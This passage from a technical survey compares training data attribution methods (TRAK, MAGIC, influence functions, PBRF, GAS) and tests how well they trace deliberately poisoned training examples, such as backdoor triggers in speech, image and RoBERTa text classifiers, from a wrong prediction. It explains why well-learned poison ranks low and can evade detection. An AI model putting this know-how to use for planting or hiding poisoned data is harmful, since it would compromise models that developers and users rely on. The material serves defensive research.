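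Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from the spread between runs on the same subset and subtract it. Two runs per subset are enough. On an image task and two language tasks, this correction reproduced the standard five-run score at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the LDS assesses only sums of individual scores, so it cannot distinguish between two accounts of the data that assign the same individual scores but differ on how examples combine. The LDS also relies on random subsets, which are unlikely to exclude a whole attack. If an attacker has planted 250 documents, a random half of the corpus will contain about 125 of them, and the chance that it contains none is negligible. A high LDS is good evidence that a method tracks causes, but the standard test does not measure the effect of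 removing the whole attack.

### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approach the accuracy of datamodels by training a handful of models instead of hundreds of thousands. It approximates the neural network with a logistic regression model, then replaces most of the retraining with a formula that is accurate for logistic regression.

The first step is to linearise the network. Near the final weights θ̂, the output on any example is approximately

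f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ̂) + ∇f(z; θ̂) · (θ − θ̂)

For a classifier, f is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. The right-hand side is linear in θ, so it amounts to a logistic regression whose input is the gradient ∇f(z; θ̂) instead of the image's pixels.

That regression has as many inputs as the network has weights. TRAK reduces the number of inputs by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix. A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which are the only information about the gradients that the regression uses. For a network with 10 million weights, projecting each gradient to 4,000 numbers shrinks the matrix that must be inverted from 100 trillion entries to 16 million.

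The score of training example zᵢ is then

τᵢ = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is the projected gradient, Φ stacks the projected gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to zᵢ's label. A positive score means that zᵢ raises f for the label attached to the query. Park and colleagues note that one can also derive this formula as an influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.

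TRAK then averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to smooth out differences between seeds. Finally, it shrinks every score towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets the smallest ones to zero, for the same reason that datamodels penalise large weights.

TRAK reached about the same LDS as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, on average over the image and language tasks that Park and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's LDS was 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from only five training runs, so most of the benefit is available without many full runs. Stopping training early lowered the LDS more. With a smaller projection, it fell from 0.308 for 100 fully trained models to 0.100 for 100 models trained for a single epoch.

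These are moderate correlations, even allowing for the noise in the test. The correlations were lower still for the scores of individual examples. Among the CIFAR-10 images to which datamodels gave a nonzero weight, the rank correlation with the datamodel weights was 0.26 for TRAK's scores, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. An investigator needs a method that ranks individual examples well, and a method can evidently do this poorly even when it predicts the combined effect of thousands of examples fairly well.

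Deletion tests were more encouraging for TRAK. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, mT5-small, on short texts and tried to find the texts behind each fact it had learned. TRAK was worse at finding texts that stated the fact than BM25, a standard search formula that matches words. It scored 0.42, against 0.77 for BM25 and 0.09 for TracIn, on a scale where 1 means a correct text always comes first. But when they deleted the texts each method had picked and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts fell by 34% for TRAK's choices and by 10% for BM25's. Deleting the texts that actually stated the facts lowered it by 12%.

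The model had apparently learned many of the facts indirectly, perhaps by combining texts or copying the pattern of a similar sentence. This matters when looking for poisoned examples, because the training documents that most resemble a harmful output may not be the ones that caused it.

### MAGIC

TRAK and datamodels both predict the average behaviour of newly trained models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead studies how one specific model would have turned out if only its training data had been different. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so the final model depends only on the data and not on seed noise.

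Each training example has a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is deleted. The query's loss is then a function of these weights, and its derivative with respect to them is the metagradient. Influence functions estimate the same kind of derivative by assuming that training reached a minimum. MAGIC computes it exactly by applying the chain rule backward through every step of the actual run.

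For plain gradient descent, the calculation starts from Δ_T, the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights. At each earlier step t, it loads the weights θₜ and the batch, gives every example z in the batch a contribution of

η ∇L(z; θₜ) · Δₜ₊₁

and then carries Δ one step further back:

Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ) Δₜ₊₁

Here Hₜ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. An example's score is the sum of its contributions. With this sign convention, a positive score means that deleting the example would raise the query's loss.

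The contribution looks almost identical to TracIn's, but TracIn uses the query's gradient as it was at step t, while MAGIC uses the gradient at the end of training and adjusts it for the steps in between. In the one-parameter model with a step size of 0.1, each step back multiplies Δ by 0.9. A training step 20 steps before the last one therefore gets 12% of the credit that the same gradient would get at the last step, which equals the share of its effect that remains at the end of training.

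The backward pass needs the weights from every step, and a large model's training run has too many to store. Ilyas and Engstrom used an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps only a few saved states and recomputes the rest when it needs them. For a run of T steps, the number of saved states grows with log T, and the extra computation grows with T log T. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), includes an alternative that stores about √T states and keeps the computation proportional to T.

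Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random parts of the training set and retraining with the same seed and data order. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (an efficient influence-function approximation), reached about 0.25 at best. On the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two were no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects accurately, while the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

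Quirke and colleagues wrote their own version and got similar results. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and compared the predictions with results from 400 retrained models.

| Method | Approach | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant in each | 0.387 |
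| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Part of this gap arises because TRAK was built to predict an average over seeds but was tested here on predicting one particular run. Its 0.355 on CIFAR-10 and MAGIC's 0.96 also come from different tests, with half of the data removed in one and 1% in the other. Still, a developer who wants to know why the deployed model misread a sign needs predictions about the particular run that produced it.

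MAGIC's predictions are still linear, and they become less accurate as more data is removed. A later paper, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), reports that the exact metagradient had an average LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

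A harder limitation is that the training procedure must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights makes only a small change in the metagradient. Many standard procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom say that a smooth variant usually exists but can take work to find. Their simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, which leaves the data from those first steps without scores.

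If the developer did not record the seed and the data order, or used a training procedure that is not smooth, they must train a new model before applying MAGIC, and the new model may not make the mistake under investigation.

### Cost per query

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10 this took about 15 minutes on one A100, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long for a single query. Their total time hardly rises with more queries, but MAGIC's rises in proportion, so a thousand queries would take it about 250 hours.

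An investigator can often avoid this by combining queries. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 130 million tokens, training only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA). They then looked for the tokens that had improved its answers on a test of biosecurity knowledge, treating the whole test as one query. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. Similarly, a developer with 20 photographs of stickered stop signs could add up their losses and use a single query to find the training pictures that caused the shared error.

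Combining queries gives one combined answer for all of them. Chen and colleagues estimate the separate answers with sketching, which reconstructs a large table from a small number of measurements. The table has a row for each query and a column for each training example. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass on any weighted mixture of queries returns the same mixture of their rows. After measuring a limited number of mixtures, the method estimates each row as the closest match it can build from the measurements. Finding that match takes one additional forward pass through the training run per mixture.

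A variant called MAGE picks the mixtures to minimise the total squared error in the table, and the queries with the largest influence scores dominate that total. SPELL rescales the queries so that they count equally, which suits the LDS better. With 100 measurements for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE had the lower relative error (0.16 against 0.78), but SPELL had the higher LDS (0.45 against 0.34).

SPELL needs less computation than MAGIC but loses most of MAGIC's accuracy. With 50 measurements for 500 queries, it used a tenth of the backward passes, and its LDS was 0.34 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC. On the children's stories, it was 0.39, compared with 0.995. Random mixtures did worse than SPELL, at 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on the stories. Sketching therefore makes sense for surveying hundreds of outputs, and MAGIC's full calculation for explaining one known error.

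Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full differentiation that the budget allows. But access to the training run often determines the choice before budget does. For a model such as Llama, whose developer released only the final weights, outsiders can apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning they did themselves.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
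| Influence function | Effect of reweighting an example, assuming that training reached a minimum | Final weights and training data | One inverse-Hessian calculation per query, plus a gradient for every training example |
| TracInCP | An example's share of the change in the query's loss during training | Several checkpoints, their step sizes and the training data | A gradient for every training example at every checkpoint |
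| Representer points | An example's share of a class score, through the last layer only | Final model with a refitted last layer | Seconds to refit on CIFAR-10, then 0.1 seconds per query |
| Datamodels | Average effect of including an example, over random subsets and seeds | The full training procedure | 300,000 training runs for CIFAR-10, shared by all queries |
| TRAK | An approximation to the same average effect | Several trained models or checkpoints | About 5 to 100 training runs for CIFAR-10, plus a gradient for every example in each model, shared by all queries |
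| MAGIC | Exact first-order effect on one particular model | The seed, the data order and a smooth training procedure | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query |
| SPELL | An approximation to MAGIC for many queries | The same as MAGIC | One backward and one forward pass per mixture, with 50 to 100 mixtures for 500 queries in the tests |

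## Are the scores accurate on deep networks?

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss on a network with only 2,616 weights. When other researchers repeated the comparison on larger networks, they usually found much weaker agreement. They disagree about whether the scores are inaccurate, the retraining used as the benchmark is unreliable, or the two measure different things.

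### The evidence for fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. It had one hidden layer of five neurons and classified irises into three species using four measurements of each flower. They took the test flower with the highest loss and deleted the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time. After each deletion, they trained the network for another 7,500 steps, starting from the existing weights. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss was 0.97 when the original training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 when it didn't.

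The scores were less accurate on larger networks. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 neurons, and it also fell considerably when the network had eight layers.

Basu and colleagues suggest several causes. The formula assumes that the curvature at the trained weights still describes the loss after a training example is removed. In deeper networks, the steepest curvature was larger and the predicted shifts in the weights matched the real shifts less well, especially beyond five layers. This correlation doesn't prove that the larger curvature caused the errors. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so the calculation needed damping, and the predicted shifts were again far from the real ones. The solver, a stochastic recursion, added a smaller error that grew with depth. Its scores agreed slightly less with retraining than scores from the exact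 Hessian did.

The rank correlation also depended on which test image was the query, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST. Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks on two queries each, the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each query they deleted the 40 training images with the highest scores, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

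| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The high-loss columns are probably more relevant for tracing an error, which starts from a misclassified image with a high loss against its correct label. ResNet-50 does poorly even in those columns. Weight decay isn't a general remedy either, since VGG13 reached 0.73 on CIFAR-10 without it.

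The test also favors the method because it deletes only images that the method already ranks highly, so it can't reveal a poisoned image that the method ranks too low. When Basu and colleagues instead chose training images at the 30th percentile of scores for the small MNIST network, agreement with retraining was much worse.

On ImageNet, the correlations for two randomly chosen test images were below 0.15. But the benchmark was also in doubt, because training ResNet-50 for two more epochs on the complete dataset lowered the loss on one of those images by 0.679. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of groups of examples in such large models.

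Imperceptible changes to a test image can also change which training images rank as most influential, even when the predicted label stays the same (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*).

### The proximal Bregman response

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) agree that influence scores often fail to predict the results of retraining, but argue that the scores accurately estimate something else. To show this, they divide the discrepancy between the scores and the retraining results into five parts.

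The warm-start gap arises because an influence function describes changes near the current weights, while proper retraining starts again from the initial weights. When the loss is not strictly convex, retraining can end at different weights.

In a model with two weights, both starting at 0, suppose one weight responds to the shape of a sign and the other to a sticker. Only one training picture, the poisoned one, has a sticker, and training on it raises the sticker weight to 1. If the developer deletes this picture and retrains from scratch, the sticker weight stays at 0 and the backdoor never forms. If the developer instead continues from the trained weights, the sticker weight stays at 1, because no remaining picture affects it, and the backdoor persists.

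The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the new weights near the old ones. In the earlier example with the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, deleting the 10 should move the fit from 2 to 0. With damping of 0.1, the fit moves only to 0.22.

The non-convergence gap appears when training stops early. Suppose training stopped when the fit had reached only 1.5. Deleting one of the zeros and then training to the end would move the fit to 2.5, a shift of 1.0. Half of that shift would have happened without the deletion, because further training on the full dataset would have moved the fit to 2. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of this extra training as a nuisance, and argue that a score that leaves it out may be more useful than retraining.

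The last two parts are approximation errors. Linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line, and solver error from approximating the inverse-Hessian product.

Bae and colleagues then define a quantity that already includes the first three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the trained weights, converged or not, then deleting z gives the weights θ that minimise

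(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here f is the network's output and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one, using a measure matched to the loss. For half squared error, it is half the squared difference. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to their old values, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to their old values. The PBRF therefore describes how the model changes when it is pushed away from z with as little other change as possible.

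In the example that stopped at 1.5, with no damping, the PBRF for deleting a zero is a shift of 0.375. This is much closer to the actual shift of 0.5 than to the 1.0 that simple retraining suggests.

To test the idea, Bae and colleagues trained several networks on a tenth of MNIST and deleted 20 random training images from each, one at a time. They compared the influence function's predictions with three different benchmarks, and found these rank correlations:

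| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation is imprecise because only 20 deletions were made per network, and random images are a harder test than the highly ranked ones Basu and colleagues deleted. Even so, the last column differs greatly from the others. The first three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement across image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model. The linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

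Their results also differ from those of Basu and colleagues on network size. Wider networks had less linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect on any of the five parts. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. An attack usually involves many examples, so the scores may be less accurate at predicting the effect of removing all of them.

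### Does the PBRF help to find poison?

Bae and colleagues say that the PBRF can replace leave-one-out retraining in tasks such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, which need a good ranking more than the exact size of each effect. The PBRF also suits a developer who plans to repair the deployed model with brief further training, since the repaired model will stay close to the existing weights.

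Close agreement with the PBRF isn't enough for a developer who plans to delete the poison and retrain from scratch. In the sticker example, the poisoned picture is the only cause of the backdoor, but the model fits it perfectly, so the gradient of its loss is zero and the PBRF predicts no change. Real classifiers rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so the poisoned pictures may still rank highly even if their scores are far too small. The developer needs separate evidence that deleting the top-ranked pictures removes the behaviour.

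Even exactly computed scores can rank examples very differently depending on how the model is assumed to respond to a change in an example's weight. In their logistic regression on pictures of clothing, Li and colleagues ranked examples by the effect of a single training step and by the effect of full re-optimisation, which the inverse Hessian describes. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated.

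A more accurate Hessian still helps, particularly for large models, where researchers have to use rougher approximations. One of these, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other its gradients. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) tested this family of approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits and found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's estimates of how strong the curvature is in each direction, which EK-FAC corrects.

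### Problems with the benchmark

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, questioned the validation procedure. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on accuracy. They attribute the difference from the 2020 result to the earlier study's lack of statistical tests. But they also changed the experiment by computing influence through the last layer only and retraining only that layer after each deletion, which may explain part of the difference.

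They also object to rank correlation as a measure of accuracy. In one example, an iris network and an MNIST network both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the iris predictions matched the true changes in loss except in scale, while the MNIST predictions differed from them substantially. This objection matters less in a search for poisoned examples, because the investigator works down a ranked list and has little need for the exact predicted loss.

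Their criticism of retraining from the trained weights is more serious. On the iris data, the query's loss settled smoothly during retraining. On MNIST it jumped sharply, which suggests that the network had left the minimum whose curvature the influence function describes. Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from the trained weights gave similar correlations to retraining from scratch, but Bae and colleagues' results suggest the two can differ a lot.

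Dataset size adds another difficulty. Each of 150 flowers carries 1/150 of the weight in the training loss, while each of MNIST's 60,000 training digits carries 1/60,000, which is 400 times less. Disturbances from retraining can easily be larger than the effect of deleting one digit.

Epifano and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the flawed tests provide no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. In their experiments on larger datasets, the correlation was significant only for a small network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the networks grew. They acknowledge that they could not determine exactly where or why the validation procedure fails. Their iris result weakens the claim that size alone explains the failures, but it gives no evidence that the scores work on large networks.

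### Training randomness

Variation between training runs would complicate even a perfect benchmark. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores are inconsistent across random seeds. It proposes defining an example's influence as how easily one could distinguish models trained with the example from models trained without it, given the natural variation within each group.

Averaging over seeds is simpler but can hide important effects. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the training point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, a backdoor that forms in only some training runs could have a modest average effect yet be fully active in the deployed model.

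Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a reason why influence functions work on deep networks. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the scores approximate the result of differentiating through a long enough training run. The proof does not require a convex loss.

Randomness explains some of the low scores in published tests, but how much depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, correcting for it with the formula of Vary and colleagues would raise TRAK's LDS from 0.355 to roughly 0.46. Seed noise is much weaker for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, where a perfect method would still score about 0.96. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464 on that task, and the same correction raises it only to about 0.48, so most of the remaining error must have another source.

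Wang and colleagues note that averaging the scores from several models, as TRAK does, can also help with the warm-start problem. Averaging is less useful for explaining a fault that only one model has.

### Dependence on the training recipe

Methods that differentiate through the training run can avoid seed noise by replaying the same run. They still rely on a linear approximation, whose accuracy depends on how the model was trained. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this accuracy by removing an example from a single training step and replaying all the later steps.

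For a small network on MNIST, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.786 with a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 0.205 with a learning rate of 0.001. The correlation also fell for fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B, from 0.665 at the lowest learning rate to 0.276 at the highest. Larger steps make the approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate until training ends, so the effects of early examples are the hardest to predict.

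The formula also has to match the optimiser. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001, a formula that accounted for AdamW had a correlation of 0.734, compared with 0.372 for one that assumed plain gradient descent.

Even exact metagradients can give inaccurate scores when training runs are long. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included worked examples, simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal explanations and snippets of code. The query was the loss on arithmetic problems that combined operations in an order absent from the training data.

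The smaller model trained for 30,518 steps, and the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step the calculation moved backward. Over the full run, that growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, while a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the metagradient made the scores finite but not useful. Their LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another, each measured on only 12 retrained subsets, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

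A smoother training procedure might have helped, but stronger damping in the optimiser stopped the model from learning the task. The model trained this way solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 for the original.

Lee and colleagues got much more accurate scores over short stretches of training. They took saved checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for another 100 steps, and scored only the data from those steps. The median LDS across queries was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave an LDS close to zero on the same retraining tests.

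However, using a short stretch of training did not always make the scores accurate. In the smaller model, the LDS was −0.08 in a 400-step stretch and 0.08 in a stretch with 64 sequences per batch. Batch size and number of steps changed together in these tests, so the cause of each failure is unclear. A high LDS in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the scores will be accurate in another, and it is safer to repeat the retraining check on the run under investigation.

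The ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks on runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation with the original scores was at most 0.09. A developer who didn't record the original run therefore can't train a replacement, score its data and assume that the same documents caused the original model's error.

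Results were more stable for types of data than for individual blocks. Worked examples and simple facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. Poisoned documents written to a common pattern might also stand out as a group, even if their individual ranks change from run to run, but this experiment did not include an attack.

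### Do the top-ranked examples contain the cause?

An investigator can't tell from high agreement with retraining what will be at the top of the list. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked this with GPT-2-type language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They picked a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the sentences that contained it, and trained a second model on the rest. For queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, they counted how many of each query's ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the removed pattern or fact.

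To focus on the property itself, they ranked sentences by the score for the correct version of a query, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus the score for an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself". The table shows the best result among three influence methods for the models trained on the most data.

| Property | Share of the top ten containing it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
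| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself" or "herself" matching its subject | up to 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

The influence methods beat BM25, the word-matching formula, in most of these tests. BM25 matched them on word order in questions, and for "himself" and "herself" every sentence in its top ten contained the pattern. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar was best for facts, while plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. These results all come from a single training seed, so they may partly reflect chance.

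A highly ranked sentence may have influenced the model even if it lacks the target property. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Most of the other highly ranked sentences for grammar contained related clues. The removal test shows that the target sentences mattered, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the rest.

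The results for facts are less convincing. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. An investigator looking for the source of a planted false claim could therefore find many harmless mentions of the same person or place ranked above the poisoned document.

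Contrasting a right answer with a wrong one made a large difference for some properties. For the reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone did not bring the relevant examples to the top. An investigator can usually construct a similar contrast, because they have both the model's wrong answer and the answer it should have given.

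## How well can poisoned examples be recovered from a known wrong prediction?

In the tests below, each attribution method starts from a wrong prediction by an image, speech or text classifier whose training data included deliberately poisoned examples. Some methods recover nearly all of these examples while others do no better than random selection, and the result depends as much on the attack as on the method.

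### Why well-learned poison ranks low

Hammoudeh and Lowd designed a test that should have been very easy. They took 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes, added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane", and trained networks to tell the two classes apart. The networks classified every new handwritten zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the 150 zeros split such images almost evenly between the two classes, so the added zeros caused the misclassifications.

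Hammoudeh and Lowd then picked a new zero as the query for each of 30 networks and scored the training set with influence functions, representer points, TracIn and TracInCP. None of these methods consistently put the planted zeros in its top five. Influence functions gave the highest scores to frog images, which are not labeled "airplane".

The methods failed because the network learned the zeros so easily. Its loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, so the zeros' gradients were tiny too. This low-loss penalty affects all four methods.

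Training on one planted zero also lowers the network's loss on the other 149, so a larger attack can make each poisoned example look less important.

TracInCP did best of the four because it also uses checkpoints from early in training, when the network had not yet learned the zeros as well. TracIn credits an example only for the training steps that used it, which made its scores erratic. During the third pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so zeros used early in that pass received far more credit than near-identical ones used later.

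Gradient size can hide a poisoned example. Suppose a model has two weights and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A noisy clean example has the gradient (10, 0), and a well-learned poisoned example has the gradient (0.1, 0.1).

| | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy clean example | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.71 |
| Poisoned example | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 |

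The clean example scores 50 times as high as the poisoned one by dot product. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the gradients, and the poisoned example then ranks first because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's.

### Comparing directions with GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd apply this correction to TracInCP and call the result gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the ranking, the score is

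GAS(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ [∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(q; θᵢ)] / [‖∇L(z; θᵢ)‖ ‖∇L(q; θᵢ)‖]

The score sums the cosine between the gradients of training example z and the query over the saved checkpoints, weighted by step size. The query is paired with the model's wrong answer, so a positive score means that z supports that answer. The query's gradient tends to be longest early in training and wherever the model has not yet settled on its final answer, so dividing by its length stops a few checkpoints from dominating the sum.

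GAS is designed to disregard gradient length, even though a longer gradient moves the weights further. It therefore no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change without an example (the example's leave-one-out influence), and is better understood as a detector of poison.

On the frogs and airplanes, the same correction improved all four methods, and the corrected versions consistently filled their top five with zeros. Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested GAS on four published attacks:

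- In the speech attack, a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes a network hear a spoken digit as the next one up. The training set contained 3,000 clean recordings and 30 poisoned ones per digit.
- In the image backdoor, the trigger is one or four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern. The attacker poisoned 150 of 10,000 photographs.
- In the text attack, 50 poisoned texts join 67,349 clean ones and make RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, misjudge the sentiment of a chosen phrase.
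- In the clean-label attack, 50 subtly altered photographs among 25,000 surround one target photograph in the network's internal representation.

Starting from one wrong prediction, the procedure removes the training examples with unusually high GAS scores, retrains the model, and repeats until the model classifies the query correctly. The attack therefore always fails on that query in the end, so the useful measure is how much poisoned and clean data the procedure removes.

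| Attack | Success rate before removal | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label images | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

These figures imply high precision. In the text attack, the procedure removed nearly all 50 poisoned texts and only about 13 clean ones. In the clean-label attack, it removed about 33 poisoned photographs and 5 clean ones. A defence built for that clean-label attack removes 4.3% of the clean data on average. In all four GAS tests, accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

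Correcting one wrong prediction also corrected most of the others. After the procedure corrected the prediction for a single recording, the speech backdoor worked on only 4.7% of its targets. The image backdoor still worked on 11.9%, so a developer should test other inputs with the trigger before trusting the repaired model.

A variant called GAS-L rescales each layer's gradient separately, because layers with large gradients can hide evidence in the others. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the query gradient's size. GAS-L did better than GAS on the image backdoor, finding 92.3% of the poison, but worse on the clean-label attack, finding 58.6%. Poison designed to keep its GAS scores low was only slightly harder to find.

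### The effects of random seeds and model flexibility

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, suggest judging attribution methods by whether they detect poison, because they found leave-one-out retraining too unstable to be a benchmark. They used two small datasets of handwritten characters, one of zeros and ones from MNIST and one of As and Bs from CoMNIST. In each, they added a trigger to some images of one class and gave them the other class's label. They then trained 20 networks with different seeds and averaged each training example's scores across them.

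On the digits, every method gave the poisoned images higher average scores than the clean ones. On the letters, only the two versions of TracIn and the cosine between final gradients did, while influence functions, representer points and the plain dot product of final gradients did not.

This pattern fits the low-loss explanation. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, and TracIn uses earlier stages of training. The methods that failed use only the final model, and their scores still depend on the loss. But the test is lenient because it compares average scores, so a method can pass even if many clean images rank above many poisoned ones.

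Averaging over models also made most methods more stable. On the digits, the top tenth of TracInCP's ranking overlapped by 62% between two single models, and by 82% between two averages of 20 models each. For influence functions, the overlap was 29% in both cases. Stability doesn't guarantee that a method finds the poison, since representer points were among the most stable methods and still failed on the letters.

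Averaging over seeds suits deliberate poisoning because the attacker usually doesn't know the developer's random seed, and so needs poison that works on most of the models training could produce.

The flexibility of the model also affects whether poison ranks highly. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, multiply the loss on the poisoned examples by a weight β and raise β from 0, where the model ignores them, to 1, where they count like any other data. The backdoor learning curve plots the model's loss on triggered test images, paired with the attacker's label, against β. Its slope at the start is

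dL/dβ = −∇L(triggered test images)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(poisoned training images)

which is a sum of influence functions in Koh and Liang's original sign convention, so a negative slope means that the poison supports the attacker's answer.

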